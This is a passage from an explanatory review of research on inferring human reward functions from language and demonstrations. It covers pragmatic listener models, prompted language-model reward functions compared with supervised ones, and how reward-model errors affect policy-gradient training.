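Suppose there are two equally likely customers, one who loves JetBlue and one who loves expensive flights. Both would choose the same flight, and either "the JetBlue flight" or "the expensive flight" would identify it. P_action for "the JetBlue flight" is 0.5 for both customers, so a listener who considers only the action learns nothing about the customer's tastes. When describing her tastes, the JetBlue lover would mention JetBlue with probability 0.9, and the other customer would with probability 0.1. With α at 0.5, the speaker model averages these probabilities with P_action, which gives "the JetBlue flight" a probability of 0.7 for the JetBlue lover and 0.3 for the other customer. On hearing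 the phrase, the listener becomes 70% confident that the customer loves JetBlue, but allows that she may have named the airline only to identify the flight.

Lin and colleagues paired crowdworkers as customers and booking assistants. The customer received a reward function, hidden from the assistant, with eight weights for features such as airline, price and number of stops. In each round both people saw three flights, and the assistant could either book one or ask the customer to describe the one she wanted. A correct booking added 25 points, a question subtracted 20 and a wrong booking subtracted 100, so customers had a reason to say things that would help in later rounds. The data contain 2,568 remarks from 813 games, ranging from "jetblue one" to long lists of likes and dislikes.

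The researchers measured how often the inferred weights picked the customer's best flight across 1,000 new sets of three flights. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| What the listener infers from | Accuracy on new flights |
|---|---|
| The action only | 52.8% |
| The description only | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |
| Exact knowledge of two of the eight weights | 51.5% |
| Exact knowledge of three of the eight weights | 60.2% |

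Using both sources beat the usual method, which relies on actions, by 6.3 percentage points. Most of this gain comes from reading the words as descriptions, because adding the action to the description gave only another 1.3 points. Modelling the speaker also mattered, since two versions that predicted the weights directly from the words, without considering what else the customer might have said, reached only 53.6% and 52.7%.

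Early in a game, customers' words were more useful than the flight choices, because customers stated their strongest preferences first. Later, customers tended to repeat themselves, while each new choice still gave some information about all eight features.

The accuracy is modest given that the test used the 91 games in which the two people had communicated best. Some of the errors came from misunderstanding the requests, since the component that mapped words to flights found the right one only 74% of the time. It used BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned on the flight data. The customers' preferences were random, so the listener could gain nothing from knowing, for example, that most people prefer cheap flights, which makes the result a cleaner test of what the words convey. Later work reused the setting for a five-round test of current language models.

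### When to give instructions and when to describe

Lin and colleagues fixed α at 0.5 for every remark, but a customer who will never use the agent again has little reason to describe her tastes. In *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022), Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues worked out what a helpful speaker should say given how long the listener will have to act alone.

In their example, a guide advises tourists who are picking mushrooms. Each patch has three mushrooms, and the tourist takes one. Green mushrooms are worth +2, red 0 and blue −2. Spots add 1, stripes subtract 1, and a solid colour changes nothing. The guide sees only the first patch and may make one remark, either an instruction ("take the spotted red one") or a description of a single feature ("blue is worth −2"). A tourist who hears an instruction follows it whenever that mushroom is available and otherwise picks at random.

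The number of patches the tourist will visit is the horizon, H. The guide chooses the remark with the highest average reward per patch:

U = (1/H) · (reward in this patch) + (1 − 1/H) · (expected reward in a random future patch)

Take a first patch with a spotted red mushroom (+1), a solid blue one (−2) and a striped blue one (−3). If the tourist always takes the best-looking mushroom and breaks ties at random, three possible remarks work out as follows:

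| Remark | This patch | Future patch | Average, H = 4 | Average, H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| "Green is worth +2" | −1.33 | 1.29 | 0.63 | 1.02 |

The instruction does as well as any other option for a single visit, but it helps little afterwards because only a third of future patches contain a spotted red mushroom. The remark about green doesn't help in the first patch, which has no green mushrooms, but it is the best of the three if the tourist visits nine or more patches. The remark about blue works well for any number of visits, but this depends on the patch being small. With more mushrooms to choose from, a single feature would identify the best one less often, and instructions would have a clearer advantage at short horizons.

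The listener can reverse this reasoning. A tourist who hears "take the spotted red one" can infer weights that make this mushroom the best of the three. If the guide was thinking only of this patch, the instruction says little about mushrooms elsewhere. If she was thinking of many patches, it says more. The tourist doesn't know her horizon, so the pragmatic listener infers it along with the reward:

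P(w | u, patch) ∝ Σ_H P_speaker(u | w, patch, H) · P(H) · P(w)

The sum runs over the possible horizons. Instructions suit short horizons, so hearing one raises the probability of a short horizon, and the listener generalises cautiously. A description raises the probability of a long horizon, so the listener can draw broader conclusions.

Sumers and colleagues then asked 99 people to act as guides for tourists who would visit one, two or four patches. All but three used both kinds of remark, and they preferred instructions for a single patch and descriptions otherwise. From their 2,772 remarks, a literal listener would earn an average of 0.79 in future patches, and the pragmatic listener that inferred the horizon would earn 0.94. Someone who knew all the weights would earn 1.75. A listener that wrongly assumed every guide was thinking of one patch earned 0.83, so the listener's assumptions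 about the speaker matter. The listener that knew the true horizon earned 0.93, slightly less than the one that inferred it, probably because people didn't follow the theory exactly.

The researchers also used the inferred rewards as a starting point for trial and error. After 25 mushrooms, a learner without advice had lost 12.1 points compared with perfect choices. Taking one remark literally reduced the loss to 10.2, and the pragmatic listeners reduced it to between 9.4 and 9.8.

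In theory, a speaker who cares only about the listener's reward should sometimes exaggerate, for example by calling spots +2 when they are worth +1, but the guides often preferred the true figure even when it was less helpful. A listener who expects this honesty could draw stronger conclusions from descriptions. However, the guides picked their remarks from menus, so the experiment avoids the difficulty of interpreting free text, which took up much of the earlier work.

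### Telling compared with showing

A teacher could also demonstrate instead of using words. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) compared the two methods in another version of the collecting game, with 164 pairs of people. Some teachers sent chat messages after each round, and others replayed the round while the learner watched. Some teachers saw the same coloured shapes as the learner, and others saw only what each object was worth.

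| Condition | Average final score |
|---|---|
| Chat, teacher sees colours and shapes | 100 |
| Demonstration, teacher sees colours and shapes | 98 |
| Demonstration, teacher sees only values | 105 |
| Chat, teacher sees only values | 59 |
| No teacher | 59 |
| Player sees the values directly | 168 |

Chat and demonstration worked about equally well when teachers saw what the learners saw, but otherwise chat was no better than having no teacher. Teachers who couldn't see the colours wrote things like "top left corner is the best", which didn't help in the next round, when the objects had moved. Demonstrators collected the valuable objects in either case, and the learner could see that these were, say, pink circles.

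But demonstrations were less precise, because someone who watches a teacher collect a pink circle can't tell whether the teacher wanted it because it was pink, a circle, or both. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to favour circles of every colour, while those who chatted with a fully informed teacher gave the right weight to pink circles specifically.

*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) confirmed both findings with larger samples and simpler rewards, in which every object was worth either +1 or −1. In the first experiment, 208 pairs taught rules of varying complexity, from easy ones such as "blue is good" to harder ones such as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes are good." At the end, learners gave the value of all eight types of object. Those taught through language were more accurate overall, and their advantage grew with the complexity of the rule. Learners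 who saw demonstrations tended to settle on a rule simpler than the true one.

In the second experiment, with 284 pairs, Sumers and colleagues again hid the colours and shapes from half the teachers. This greatly impaired teaching by chat but had little effect on teaching by demonstration. Teachers found demonstrating easy, and 75% of their demonstrations earned the highest possible score. Learners found it hard to learn from the demonstrations because they had to work out the rule themselves.

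Language can therefore convey a complicated reward quickly, but only if the teacher and the learner share words for the features it depends on. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) removed shared conventions and trained neural networks to invent their own ways of teaching each other. There, too, the difficulty of the task affected whether language or demonstrations worked better, as did the competence of the teacher.

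### Language models as interpreters

In the collecting game, a person had to list every word for pink in advance. A language model can interpret remarks without such a list. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) keeps the linear reward and the bell curves but uses a language model for the interpretation. It combines remarks with physical corrections, such as a driver nudging the wheel of a partly automated car.

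If the driver steers away from a traffic cone, the car also drifts from the centre of its lane. From the nudge alone, the system might conclude that she dislikes lane-keeping. QuickLAP takes her words, the effect of the nudge on each feature, the current weights and a description of the scene, and prompts a language model twice:

- The first prompt asks which features the remark concerns. The system gives these a large prior variance v, so that their weights can change, and gives the rest a small one.
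- The second prompt asks how far each weight should move (the shift, μ) and how sure the language model is. The system converts this confidence into a noise variance σ², which is small when the remark is clear.

With ΔΦ for the change that the nudge made to a feature, the update for each weight can be written as:

new weight = old weight + v / (v + σ²) · (μ + σ² · ΔΦ)

Suppose the nudge raises the distance from the cone by 1 and lowers lane-keeping by 1, and v is 1 for features that matter and 0.01 for the rest. Without any words, the physical update would change the two weights by +1 and −1. If the driver says "Stay away from the cones!" and the language model proposes a shift of 2 with σ² = 0.1, the weight on cone distance rises by 1.91. The weight on lane-keeping, with no proposed shift and σ² = 9, falls by only 0.01. If she says "Careful!" instead, the language model might mark both features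 as relevant and propose a shift of 0.5 for the cone with σ² = 9. The weights then change by +0.95 and −0.90, close to the result of the nudge alone.

Abi Nader and colleagues tested this with simulated people whose true weights they knew. The table shows the mean squared error between the inferred and true weights, after scaling both to the same overall size.

| Learner | Robot arm avoiding a block | Road with a cone and a puddle |
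|---|---|---|
| Corrections only | 0.102 | 0.594 |
| Corrections, with relevant features picked out | 0.100 | 0.303 |
| Full QuickLAP | 0.044 | 0.076 |

Picking out the relevant features helped on the road but hardly helped with the arm. Most of the remaining improvement came from the shifts the language model proposed. In the arm task, a version that used only these shifts and left the correction out of the formula did as well as the full system, with an error of 0.043. But its prompt still described what the correction had done, and removing that description made performance worse. The road result also varied with the wording of the remark by more than the average error. The paper's main claim, that error fell by over 70%, holds for the road but not for the arm, where it fell by 56%.

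The results were different with real drivers. Fifteen people without expertise corrected a simulated car with a steering wheel and spoken remarks. The full system now had a significantly lower error than the version that used only the proposed shifts, and people preferred it. The simulated remarks had named features fairly directly, as in "avoid the obstacle", whereas people said things like "move to the right lane", which describes an action but doesn't give the reason. "The JetBlue flight" has the same ambiguity, and here the physical correction helped to resolve it.

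The baselines could read the remarks only through the same language model. The comparison therefore shows that words add a lot to corrections, but not whether a language model interprets them better than a classifier trained on a few hundred labelled remarks. QuickLAP has no explicit model of why a person chose one phrase over another, so any such reasoning has to happen inside the language model. The mathematics relies on the language model's proposed shifts being right on average and its confidence being meaningful.

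Other recent methods use the language model's knowledge to learn more from demonstrations. *Masked IRL* (2025) trains a reward network on demonstrations paired with instructions. For each pair, a language model marks which parts of the situation are irrelevant, and training penalises the network if its reward depends on them. This addresses the problem of the pedestrian who always appears with dogs, provided the language model correctly infers what the person had in mind. The language model also uses the demonstration to clarify a vague instruction before the network trains on it.

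All the linear methods above need someone to choose the features first. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) relaxes this requirement. A robot estimates feature weights from demonstrations, uses the person's remarks to revise the list of features, and repeats the two steps. In the salary negotiation, a remark about courtesy could add the missing feature.

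## Can a prompted language model beat a supervised reward model given the same few examples?

Most of the learners described so far estimate weights on features listed beforehand. Kwon and colleagues used a prompted reward model that needed no such weights or features, and tested it against a small supervised model trained on the same few examples.

Their language model was text-davinci-002, a 2022 version of GPT-3 that is far weaker than current models. Using a prompted language model to provide reward has since become common. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists three sources of reward for training language models: language models acting as judges, models trained on preferences, and fixed checks, such as whether a maths answer is right.

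### From the prompt to the reward

The prompt has the four parts described earlier: the task (ρ1), the user's objective (ρ2), an account of what the agent did (ρ3) and a question (ρ4). The reward for an episode, meaning one complete game or negotiation, is:

reward = g(LLM(ρ1 + ρ2 + ρ3 + ρ4))

The plus signs join the texts end to end, and g is a short program that turns the language model's output into a number. The user writes ρ2 once, before training. Training then repeats these steps:

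1. The agent plays an episode.
2. A program converts the record of the episode into text, which becomes ρ3.
3. The language model completes the prompt. Its temperature is 0, so it always picks the most probable next word.
4. The program g searches the output for "Yes" or "No" and returns 1 or 0. In the rare cases where it finds neither, the agent skips the episode, and the accuracy figures leave it out.
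5. The agent adjusts its own weights to earn more reward.

Any reinforcement learning algorithm can use the resulting number. The user doesn't need to program, but the researchers had to write the programs in steps 2 and 4 by hand for each task.

### One explained example in the Ultimatum Game

Kwon and colleagues tested five hidden rewards in the Ultimatum Game, with the agent playing the responder. Two required the agent to reject any share below 30% or 60%, two required it to reject any share below $10 or $100, and one required it to reject everything except an equal split. Each example had a randomly generated proposal, the responder's decision, and a yes/no label for whether the decision was desirable. They tested the labels on 50 other proposals.

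With ten labelled examples and no explanations, the language model and the supervised model did about equally well, as the threshold calculation would lead us to expect. Ten random offers narrow the threshold to a range of about 18 percentage points, and guessing the middle of that range misjudges only about 5% of new offers. Both methods scored perfectly on the equal-split reward, probably because random proposals almost never divide the money exactly in half, so "reject" is nearly always right.

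The researchers then cut the ten examples to one and added a short explanation to the language model's prompt. The language model stayed accurate, but the supervised model, which could not take text as input, became much less accurate. Removing the explanation lowered the language model's labelling accuracy by an average of 31.67 percentage points and the trained agents' accuracy by 28.8 points.

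The printed prompt for the 30% reward shows why the explanation mattered so much. Its single example is an offer of $0.22 out of $10, which the responder rejects. Almost any threshold would reject an offer of 2.2%, so the label is consistent with 98 of the 100 whole-number percentage thresholds. It carries about 0.03 bits of information, too little for any method to learn the rule. But the explanation includes the threshold. The reason it gives for rejecting is that the responder "receives $0.22 < $3", and $3 is 30% of the $10 being divided.

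The explanation in the prompt contains the one number that the learner is supposed to infer, so the language model only has to compare new offers with it. Kwon and colleagues write that they did not explicitly mention the user's objective in the prompt, and no sentence states the rule in general terms, but the question at the end also hints at it. In both the one-example and ten-example versions, this question defines a desirable outcome as one where the responder punishes selfish behaviour. From this alone, a reader would guess that low offers should be rejected.

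The experiment therefore shows that GPT-3 could learn a rule from one explained example and apply it to new cases, which the small network could not do. It doesn't show that GPT-3 learned more than the network from the same label, and the 31.67-point drop without the explanation suggests that it didn't. If GPT-3 started near its 91% average for this game, it would have labelled about 60% of proposals correctly without the explanation, no better than the supervised model's 67% average.

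### Three explained negotiations

The harder test used DealOrNoDeal, a game in which two players, Alice and Bob, negotiate over books, hats and balls. Each item is worth a different number of points to each player, up to 10 in total, and both players get nothing if they fail to agree. Alice was the agent, trained first to imitate human negotiators and then by reinforcement learning against a fixed partner.

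Kwon and colleagues defined four negotiating styles and trained Alice in each, using rewards from the language model. The table shows the hidden rules and how the resulting agents behaved.

| Style | Hidden rule for Alice | Alice's points minus Bob's | Share of Alice's moves that were unique | Negotiations ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile | Never makes the same proposal twice | 0.17 | 99% | 98% |
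| Push-over | Gets fewer points than Bob | −2.95 | 82% | 100% |
| Competitive | Gets more points than Bob | 2.92 | 74% | 88% |
| Stubborn | Repeats the same proposal | 1.36 | 52% | 82% |

The agents clearly differed in the intended ways. The push-over agent lost to Bob by about three points, the competitive agent beat him by about three, and the stubborn agent repeated itself far more than the versatile one.

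For each style, the prompt contained three negotiations, each followed by a question (such as whether Alice was a stubborn negotiator), a yes-or-no answer, and a brief reason. The supervised model trained on the same negotiations, with the yes-or-no answers as labels. The next table compares the two methods' averages over the hidden rewards in both games, with the spread after each ± sign.

| | Supervised model | Language model | True reward |
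|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game, labelling accuracy | 0.67 ± 0.34 | 0.91 ± 0.27 | – |
| Ultimatum Game, agent accuracy | 0.67 ± 0.34 | 0.90 ± 0.26 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |
| Negotiation, labelling accuracy | 0.50 ± 0.47 | 0.90 ± 0.22 | – |
| Negotiation, agent accuracy | 0.33 ± 0.42 | 0.80 ± 0.33 | 0.84 ± 0.27 |

In the negotiation game, the supervised model's labels were no more accurate than random guessing. It had matched all three training labels, but three examples were too few to show which of the many patterns in a negotiation determined the labels. Agents trained on the language model's labels did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward.

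The results vary widely, and each setting had only three random seeds. If the ± figures are standard deviations over 12 runs (four styles with three seeds each), the 0.47 gap in agent accuracy is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 0.04 gap between the language model's agents and those trained on the true reward is only a third of its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

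As in the Ultimatum Game, the explanations revealed most of the hidden rule. Alice counts as "stubborn" if she repeatedly suggests the same proposal. In the printed prompt, the explanation for the first example is "because she repeatedly suggested the same proposal", and the explanation for the second is that she did not. Kwon and colleagues say that they gave the language model only examples and no definitions, but these explanations are close to a definition. The language model still had to check a new transcript for repeated proposals, which is harder than comparing an offer with $3.

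### The supervised model

The result depends heavily on the supervised models used for comparison, neither of which was pretrained on language. In the Ultimatum Game, the supervised model was a network with one hidden layer of 32 units. It took the proposed split as numbers and trained for five passes through its examples. In the negotiation game, it was a somewhat larger network with three parts that processed different inputs: the number of items and their values, the sequence of moves, and the final split along with whether the players had agreed. It trained for up to 50 passes.

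The two methods received the same examples and labels, but nearly everything else differed:

| Choice | Method it favours |
|---|---|
| The network received offers and moves as tidy numbers, not text | Supervised model |
| In the Ultimatum Game, the researchers kept the version of the network that scored best on the test proposals | Supervised model |
| The prompt included explanations | Language model |
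| The question named the style, as in "stubborn" | Language model |
| The printed transcripts gave each player's final points | Language model |
| Only the language model had pretraining | Language model |
| The researchers refined the wording of the prompts | Language model |

Choosing a network by its test score makes it look better than it is, because the test cases are no longer unseen. But with only five passes, there were few versions to choose from, so the effect was probably small.

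Kwon and colleagues argue that the numerical inputs made the task easier for the network. That is plausible for the Ultimatum Game but less so for the push-over and competitive styles, where the hidden rule compares Alice's points with Bob's. The printed transcripts end with both totals, but by the researchers' description, the network received the items, their values and the final split. It would have had to learn to multiply each player's items by their values, add up the results and compare the totals.

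The researchers estimated sample efficiency by adding labelled negotiations, with equal numbers of yes and no, until the network matched the accuracy the language model reached with three. This took hundreds of extra labels because the network had to learn both the preference and what a repeated proposal is from scratch. If a programmer had given it a single input recording whether Alice repeated herself, one yes and one no would have been enough to learn "stubborn" or "versatile". The language model already had the concept from pretraining, and the explanation pointed to it. Later studies used stronger baselines that were pretrained themselves or had access to the explanations.

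### Changing the prompt

Ordinary people would get little use from a method that works only with carefully chosen wording, so Kwon and colleagues varied the prompt for the stubborn style, one part at a time. They replaced "stubborn" with "headstrong", "obstinate" and the rare word "froward". They also drew new example negotiations, with labels that were mixed, all yes or all no. They then tried two other sets of explanations, one better than the other, and no explanations.

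| Prompt | Labelling accuracy for "stubborn" |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 ± 0.16 |
| Synonyms for "stubborn" | 0.91 ± 0.28 |
| Other example negotiations | 0.93 ± 0.28 |
| Other explanations or none | 0.79 ± 0.33 |
| Supervised model | 0.58 ± 0.48 |

The explanations mattered most, and the choice of negotiations hardly mattered. In some of the new sets of negotiations, every label was the same. A supervised model trained on such a set would learn only to give that answer every time, but the language model could still learn what to look for from the explanations, even from one like "she did not repeatedly suggest the same proposal."

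Every variation beat the supervised model, including the prompt without explanations. That last comparison is the fairest in the paper, because both methods had three labelled negotiations and no explanations. But the language model still had the word "stubborn", and a reader who knows the word can guess much of the rule without any examples. Removing that advantage would have required replacing the style's name with a meaningless label. The accuracy of 0.79 is an average over three conditions, so the accuracy without explanations may have been lower.

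The researchers also removed the task description from the Ultimatum Game prompts. Labelling accuracy fell by 4.4 points with ten examples but rose by 8 points with one explained example, even though the prompt contained less information. Changes of this size are probably noise or effects of the prompt's wording, so differences of less than about ten points elsewhere in the paper may not be meaningful either.

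### Objectives with no examples

For well-known objectives, a user may not need examples at all. Kwon and colleagues tested this with four classic two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. In each game, both players choose between two actions, giving four possible outcomes. The language model had to pick the outcomes that satisfied one of four objectives:

- total welfare: the two rewards have the highest sum
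- equality: both players get the same reward
- Rawlsian fairness: the worse-off player gets as much as possible
- Pareto-optimality: neither player could do better without the other doing worse

The prompt listed the four outcomes and their payoffs, named the objective, and included instructions to define it and think step by step. A response that included any wrong outcome scored 0. There were no examples to train a supervised model on, so the baseline was the same language model with the objective removed from the prompt, leaving only the question of which options the players should select.

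Naming the objective raised labelling accuracy by 48 points over this baseline, which performed close to random guessing. The language model correctly defined every objective except Rawlsian fairness, which it got partly right, but it sometimes misapplied a correct definition.

Kwon and colleagues then scrambled the games by swapping payoffs between outcomes. In standard Chicken, for example, both players get 2 when they both choose the first action, but in the scrambled version one gets 3 and the other gets 1. The scrambled games require the same reasoning, yet the advantage over the baseline shrank to 36 points. The researchers suspect that the standard games appeared many times in GPT-3's training text. If so, some of its success came from memorization, even though the prompts never named the games.

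Agents trained on the language model's answers chose correctly every time for total welfare and equality, and 75% of the time for the other two objectives. Their average of 88% was well above the labelling accuracy of 61%, partly because an agent needs only one correct outcome. The 88% also covers only the standard games, while the 61% seems to include the scrambled ones, since its 42-point lead over the baseline is exactly midway between the leads of 48 and 36 points on the two types of game.

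The prompt's wording was chosen through trials on Battle of the Sexes, one of the four test games, which may have raised the scores slightly. More importantly, the user names the reward in these games, so they test whether the language model can recall what the name means rather than whether it can learn a hidden reward.

### Why accurate labels can train a bad agent

In the Ultimatum Game, labelling accuracy and agent accuracy were almost identical, at 0.91 and 0.90 with the language model and 0.67 for both with the supervised model. The agent makes one decision per proposal and learns that decision directly from the label, so each wrong label produces about one wrong decision.

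In a negotiation, the agent chooses which behaviour to produce, so the consequences of an error depend on where it falls. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed this for policy gradient methods, the kind of reinforcement learning that also trained Alice. These methods make a behaviour more likely if it earns more than the agent's current average and less likely if it earns less. In the simplest case, where learning about one behaviour has no direct effect on the others, the tendency to produce a behaviour y changes at this rate:

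rate = π(y) · (r(y) − V)

Here π(y) is the probability that the agent currently produces y, r(y) is the reward it receives for y, and V is its average reward. A behaviour's probability therefore rises quickly if the behaviour is both well rewarded and already common.

Suppose a user wants a versatile negotiator, and the agent starts with four behaviours. It repeats a greedy offer 40% of the time and a fair offer 30% of the time, both of which are wrong. It varies its offers in small steps 25% of the time and in large steps 5% of the time, both of which are right. The table shows what happens with three flawed reward models.

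| Reward model says yes to | Labelling accuracy at the start | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | Nothing |
| All varied offers and repeated fair offers | 70% | To stop repeating greedy offers, but not fair ones |
| Only offers varied in large steps | 75% | To vary its offers every time |

The first reward model is the one from earlier that always outputs "no", so every rate is 0. With the second, the average is 0.6 and the repeated fair offer has the highest rate, 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, because it is the most common rewarded behaviour. Once the greedy repeats have disappeared, at least half of the agent's negotiations will still contain a repeated offer. The third reward model wrongly rejects five sixths of the good negotiations, but it never approves a bad one. The agent moves towards the only behaviour that earns a reward, and that behaviour is correct.

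The supervised model for the versatile style resembled the first of these. It output "no" for 96% of negotiations on average, although "no" was correct for only about 70%. A model that output "yes" for a random 4% of negotiations would be correct 68% of the time but give the agent no information about versatility. The supervised model could therefore match the language model's labelling accuracy and still train a much worse agent.

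Kwon and colleagues found a similar split when they replaced GPT-3 with GPT-2, an older model with 1.5 billion weights instead of 175 billion. GPT-2 labelled negotiations 24 points more accurately than the supervised model, but the agents trained with it were 2.7 points less accurate. That second difference is too small to mean anything with three seeds, so the more accurate labelling brought no visible benefit. The averages don't show which negotiations GPT-2 mislabelled, but approving a common kind of bad negotiation would have this effect.

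A further complication is that the researchers measured labelling accuracy during training, on the negotiations the agent was producing at the time. The language model and the supervised model trained different agents, so they probably labelled different negotiations, some of which may have been easier to label than others.

Shang and colleagues sort reward errors by their effect on training:

- An error is usually benign if it gives a behaviour less than the average reward, unless that behaviour is the best one. It is also benign if the agent almost never produces the behaviour.
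- An error is harmful if it makes a bad behaviour the most rewarded one. It can also be harmful if it gives a common bad behaviour a middling reward, because the agent may get stuck there for a long time.
- An error can even be beneficial if it gives a low reward to a common but mediocre behaviour, because the agent then moves on to something better.

The formula shows how an error in the reward model can help. Suppose the best behaviour has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.08, so the mediocre behaviour has a rate of 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44, and the best one has a rate of 0.01 × 1.08, or about 0.011. The mediocre behaviour's probability therefore grows about 40 times faster, and it soon displaces the best one. Once the agent almost always does the same thing, learning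 nearly stops, because that behaviour earns about the average. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre behaviour −1, the agent learns the best one without this delay. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best behaviour is rare enough at the start.

Kwon and colleagues use rewards of only 0 or 1, but suggest using the language model's probability for "yes" to obtain graded rewards. These would carry more information, but an agent might then settle for negotiations that look only fairly versatile. Shang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a small language model to satisfy two constraints at once. When the model was already much better at one constraint, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while rewarding it only for satisfying both led it to learn both. In other trials, partial credit worked better.

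They also tested, at a larger scale, how well labelling accuracy on comparisons, the usual test for reward models, predicts training results. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using a separate reward model as the true reward. They also tried an adjusted accuracy that does not penalize a wrong ranking if the worse answers all score below the agent's average. The adjusted version usually predicted the gains better, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. This may be partly because the theory assumes a much simpler agent than a language model. Anyone choosing between a prompted and a supervised reward model should therefore train an agent on each and not rely on labelling accuracy alone.

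Even training on the true reward does not guarantee a good agent. Alice averaged only 0.84 when trained on it. For the competitive style, agents trained on the true reward more often ended without a deal, which gives both players 0 points and counts as a failure.

### People's own standards

All the results above use rules that the researchers invented and could state in one sentence. Kwon and colleagues also ran a pilot study with ten people, who each chose a negotiating style or made up their own. Four chose styles such as "polite" or "considerate", two chose "versatile", and four chose styles such as "stubborn" or "ambitious". Each person looked at ten negotiations and picked three to label and explain. The researchers trained one agent on these examples and another on the same examples with the labels reversed.

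Participants rated how well each agent matched their chosen style on a scale from 1 to 5. The first agent averaged 3.72 and the reversed one 1.56, a highly significant difference. This shows that a few examples from an ordinary user can steer an agent in the intended direction. But an agent trained to do the opposite of what the user wants is a weak baseline. The study didn't include an agent trained with a supervised reward model or one with no particular style, so it can't show that prompting works better than these alternatives.

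*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) made a tougher comparison with people's own judgements. In the first study, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples on a small grid behaved respectfully towards its neighbours. In the second, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when every option could harm someone. Each person labelled 50 scenarios to train and test the reward models.

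They adapted the method of Kwon and colleagues so that a program chose which examples the person would explain. It first picked a varied set, then added the case the language model was least certain about. They also tested a version with a "reflective" dialogue, in which a language model guesses which features the person is relying on, suggests others, and asks for a response. The supervised models were small networks, some trained on one person's labels and others on everyone's combined.

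| Reward model | Examples per person | Respectful behaviour | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with explained examples | 4 or 6 | 59% | 53% |
| The same, with reflective dialogue | 4 or 6 | 68% | 65% |
| Network for each person | 30 | 59% | 79% |
| One network for everybody | 30 | 48% | 77% |

The language model had four examples with explanations in the first study and six in the second. The scores for respectful behaviour are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on "yes" cases and the accuracy on "no" cases. A model that always gives the same answer therefore scores 50%.

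In the first study, prompting with four explained examples worked as well as training on 30 labels, which supports the claim that prompting needs less data. But both scores are low, far below the 90% for invented rules. In the second study, the language model scored barely above chance, while the network for each person reached 79%. But the networks had five times as many labels, so the comparison did not use equal data. They also received each dilemma as a list of 26 numbers that already isolated the relevant facts. A different kind of network, which received images of the dilemmas instead, reached only 67% when trained on one person's labels.

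People's standards were much more complicated than "never repeat a proposal". Blair and colleagues found 12 features that people used to judge respect, such as whether the agent stayed in its own part of the orchard or collected rubbish before apples. One person relied on a single feature and others combined seven, often with conditions and priorities. Only one pair of people used the same set of features, which explains why a network trained on everybody's labels failed. People agreed more in the car dilemmas, and pooling their labels worked well there.

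Many participants also changed their definition of respect as they saw more cases, so their early explanations could not contain the whole rule. One person reported judging several of the harder car dilemmas by "vibes", which gives a language model no rule to apply. The dialogue raised accuracy by 9 points in the first study and 12 in the second, probably because it drew out considerations that people hadn't mentioned. But it also gave the language model more text about each person, and the model's suggestions may have influenced the judgements it then had to predict.

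Blair and colleagues used gpt-3.5, which is also old now. A current model would probably read the grids and follow complicated explanations more reliably, so the low scores are weak evidence about what prompting can achieve today.

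## Does the advantage remain when the supervised model has the same pretraining or the same explanations?

Kwon and colleagues compared a prompted language model with a small network that had no pretraining and could not process the explanations. A supervised reward model initialized from a language model would be a stronger baseline. It would start with information from pretraining about what "stubborn" means, and it could train on the explanations as well as the labels. Researchers have run several similar comparisons, although most use facts or general answer quality instead of one person's private standard.

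### Four meanings of "the same data"

Suppose a user labels three negotiations as stubborn or not and explains each label in a sentence. Two methods could then have "the same data" in four senses:

| Both methods receive | What still differs | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| The labels | Pretraining, explanations, task description, way of learning | Nothing, since a gap could come from any of these |
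| The labels and explanations | Pretraining, task description, way of learning | The ability to use the text, which comes mostly from pretraining |
| The labels and pretrained starting weights | Explanations, task description, way of learning | The extra text together with the way of learning |
| The labels, explanations, pretrained weights and task description | Whether the examples go into the prompt or change the weights | The way of learning |

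The causes interact, so we can't just add up their effects. An explanation may help a language model a great deal, but it can't help a network that can't interpret language. A network can learn to interpret language from the feedback, but only poorly, as happened with the one Sumers and colleagues trained on chat messages.

Earlier training can also help a supervised model that uses no explanations. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), the PReF method learns reward features from synthetic data beforehand, so a new user's comparisons only have to determine how much each feature matters to that user. PReF learned the preferences of 28 volunteers from 15 comparisons each. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers chose the version personalised for them over GPT-4o's answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%).

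PReF used 15 comparisons, far fewer than the hundreds of labels that Kwon and colleagues' network needed without ready-made features. But the volunteers compared PReF's answers with unpersonalised ones, so the result doesn't show whether a prompted model could have done as well with the same 15 comparisons.

### Facts in the prompt or in the weights

Invented facts allow a clean comparison of prompting and fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained model's weights), because the answers cannot have appeared in the pretraining data. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, mainly with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. They either put the training material in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on it, then tested the model on statements that followed from the material but did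 not appear in it.

One dataset had 3,600 short descriptions of fictional celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington, the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In training, the names of the tested celebrities always came before their descriptions. The test reversed this order by giving the model a description and asking it to pick the right name out of four. With the descriptions in the prompt, the model was nearly always right. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, compared with 25% for guessing, because it tended to choose other celebrities' names that had appeared at the end of training sentences.

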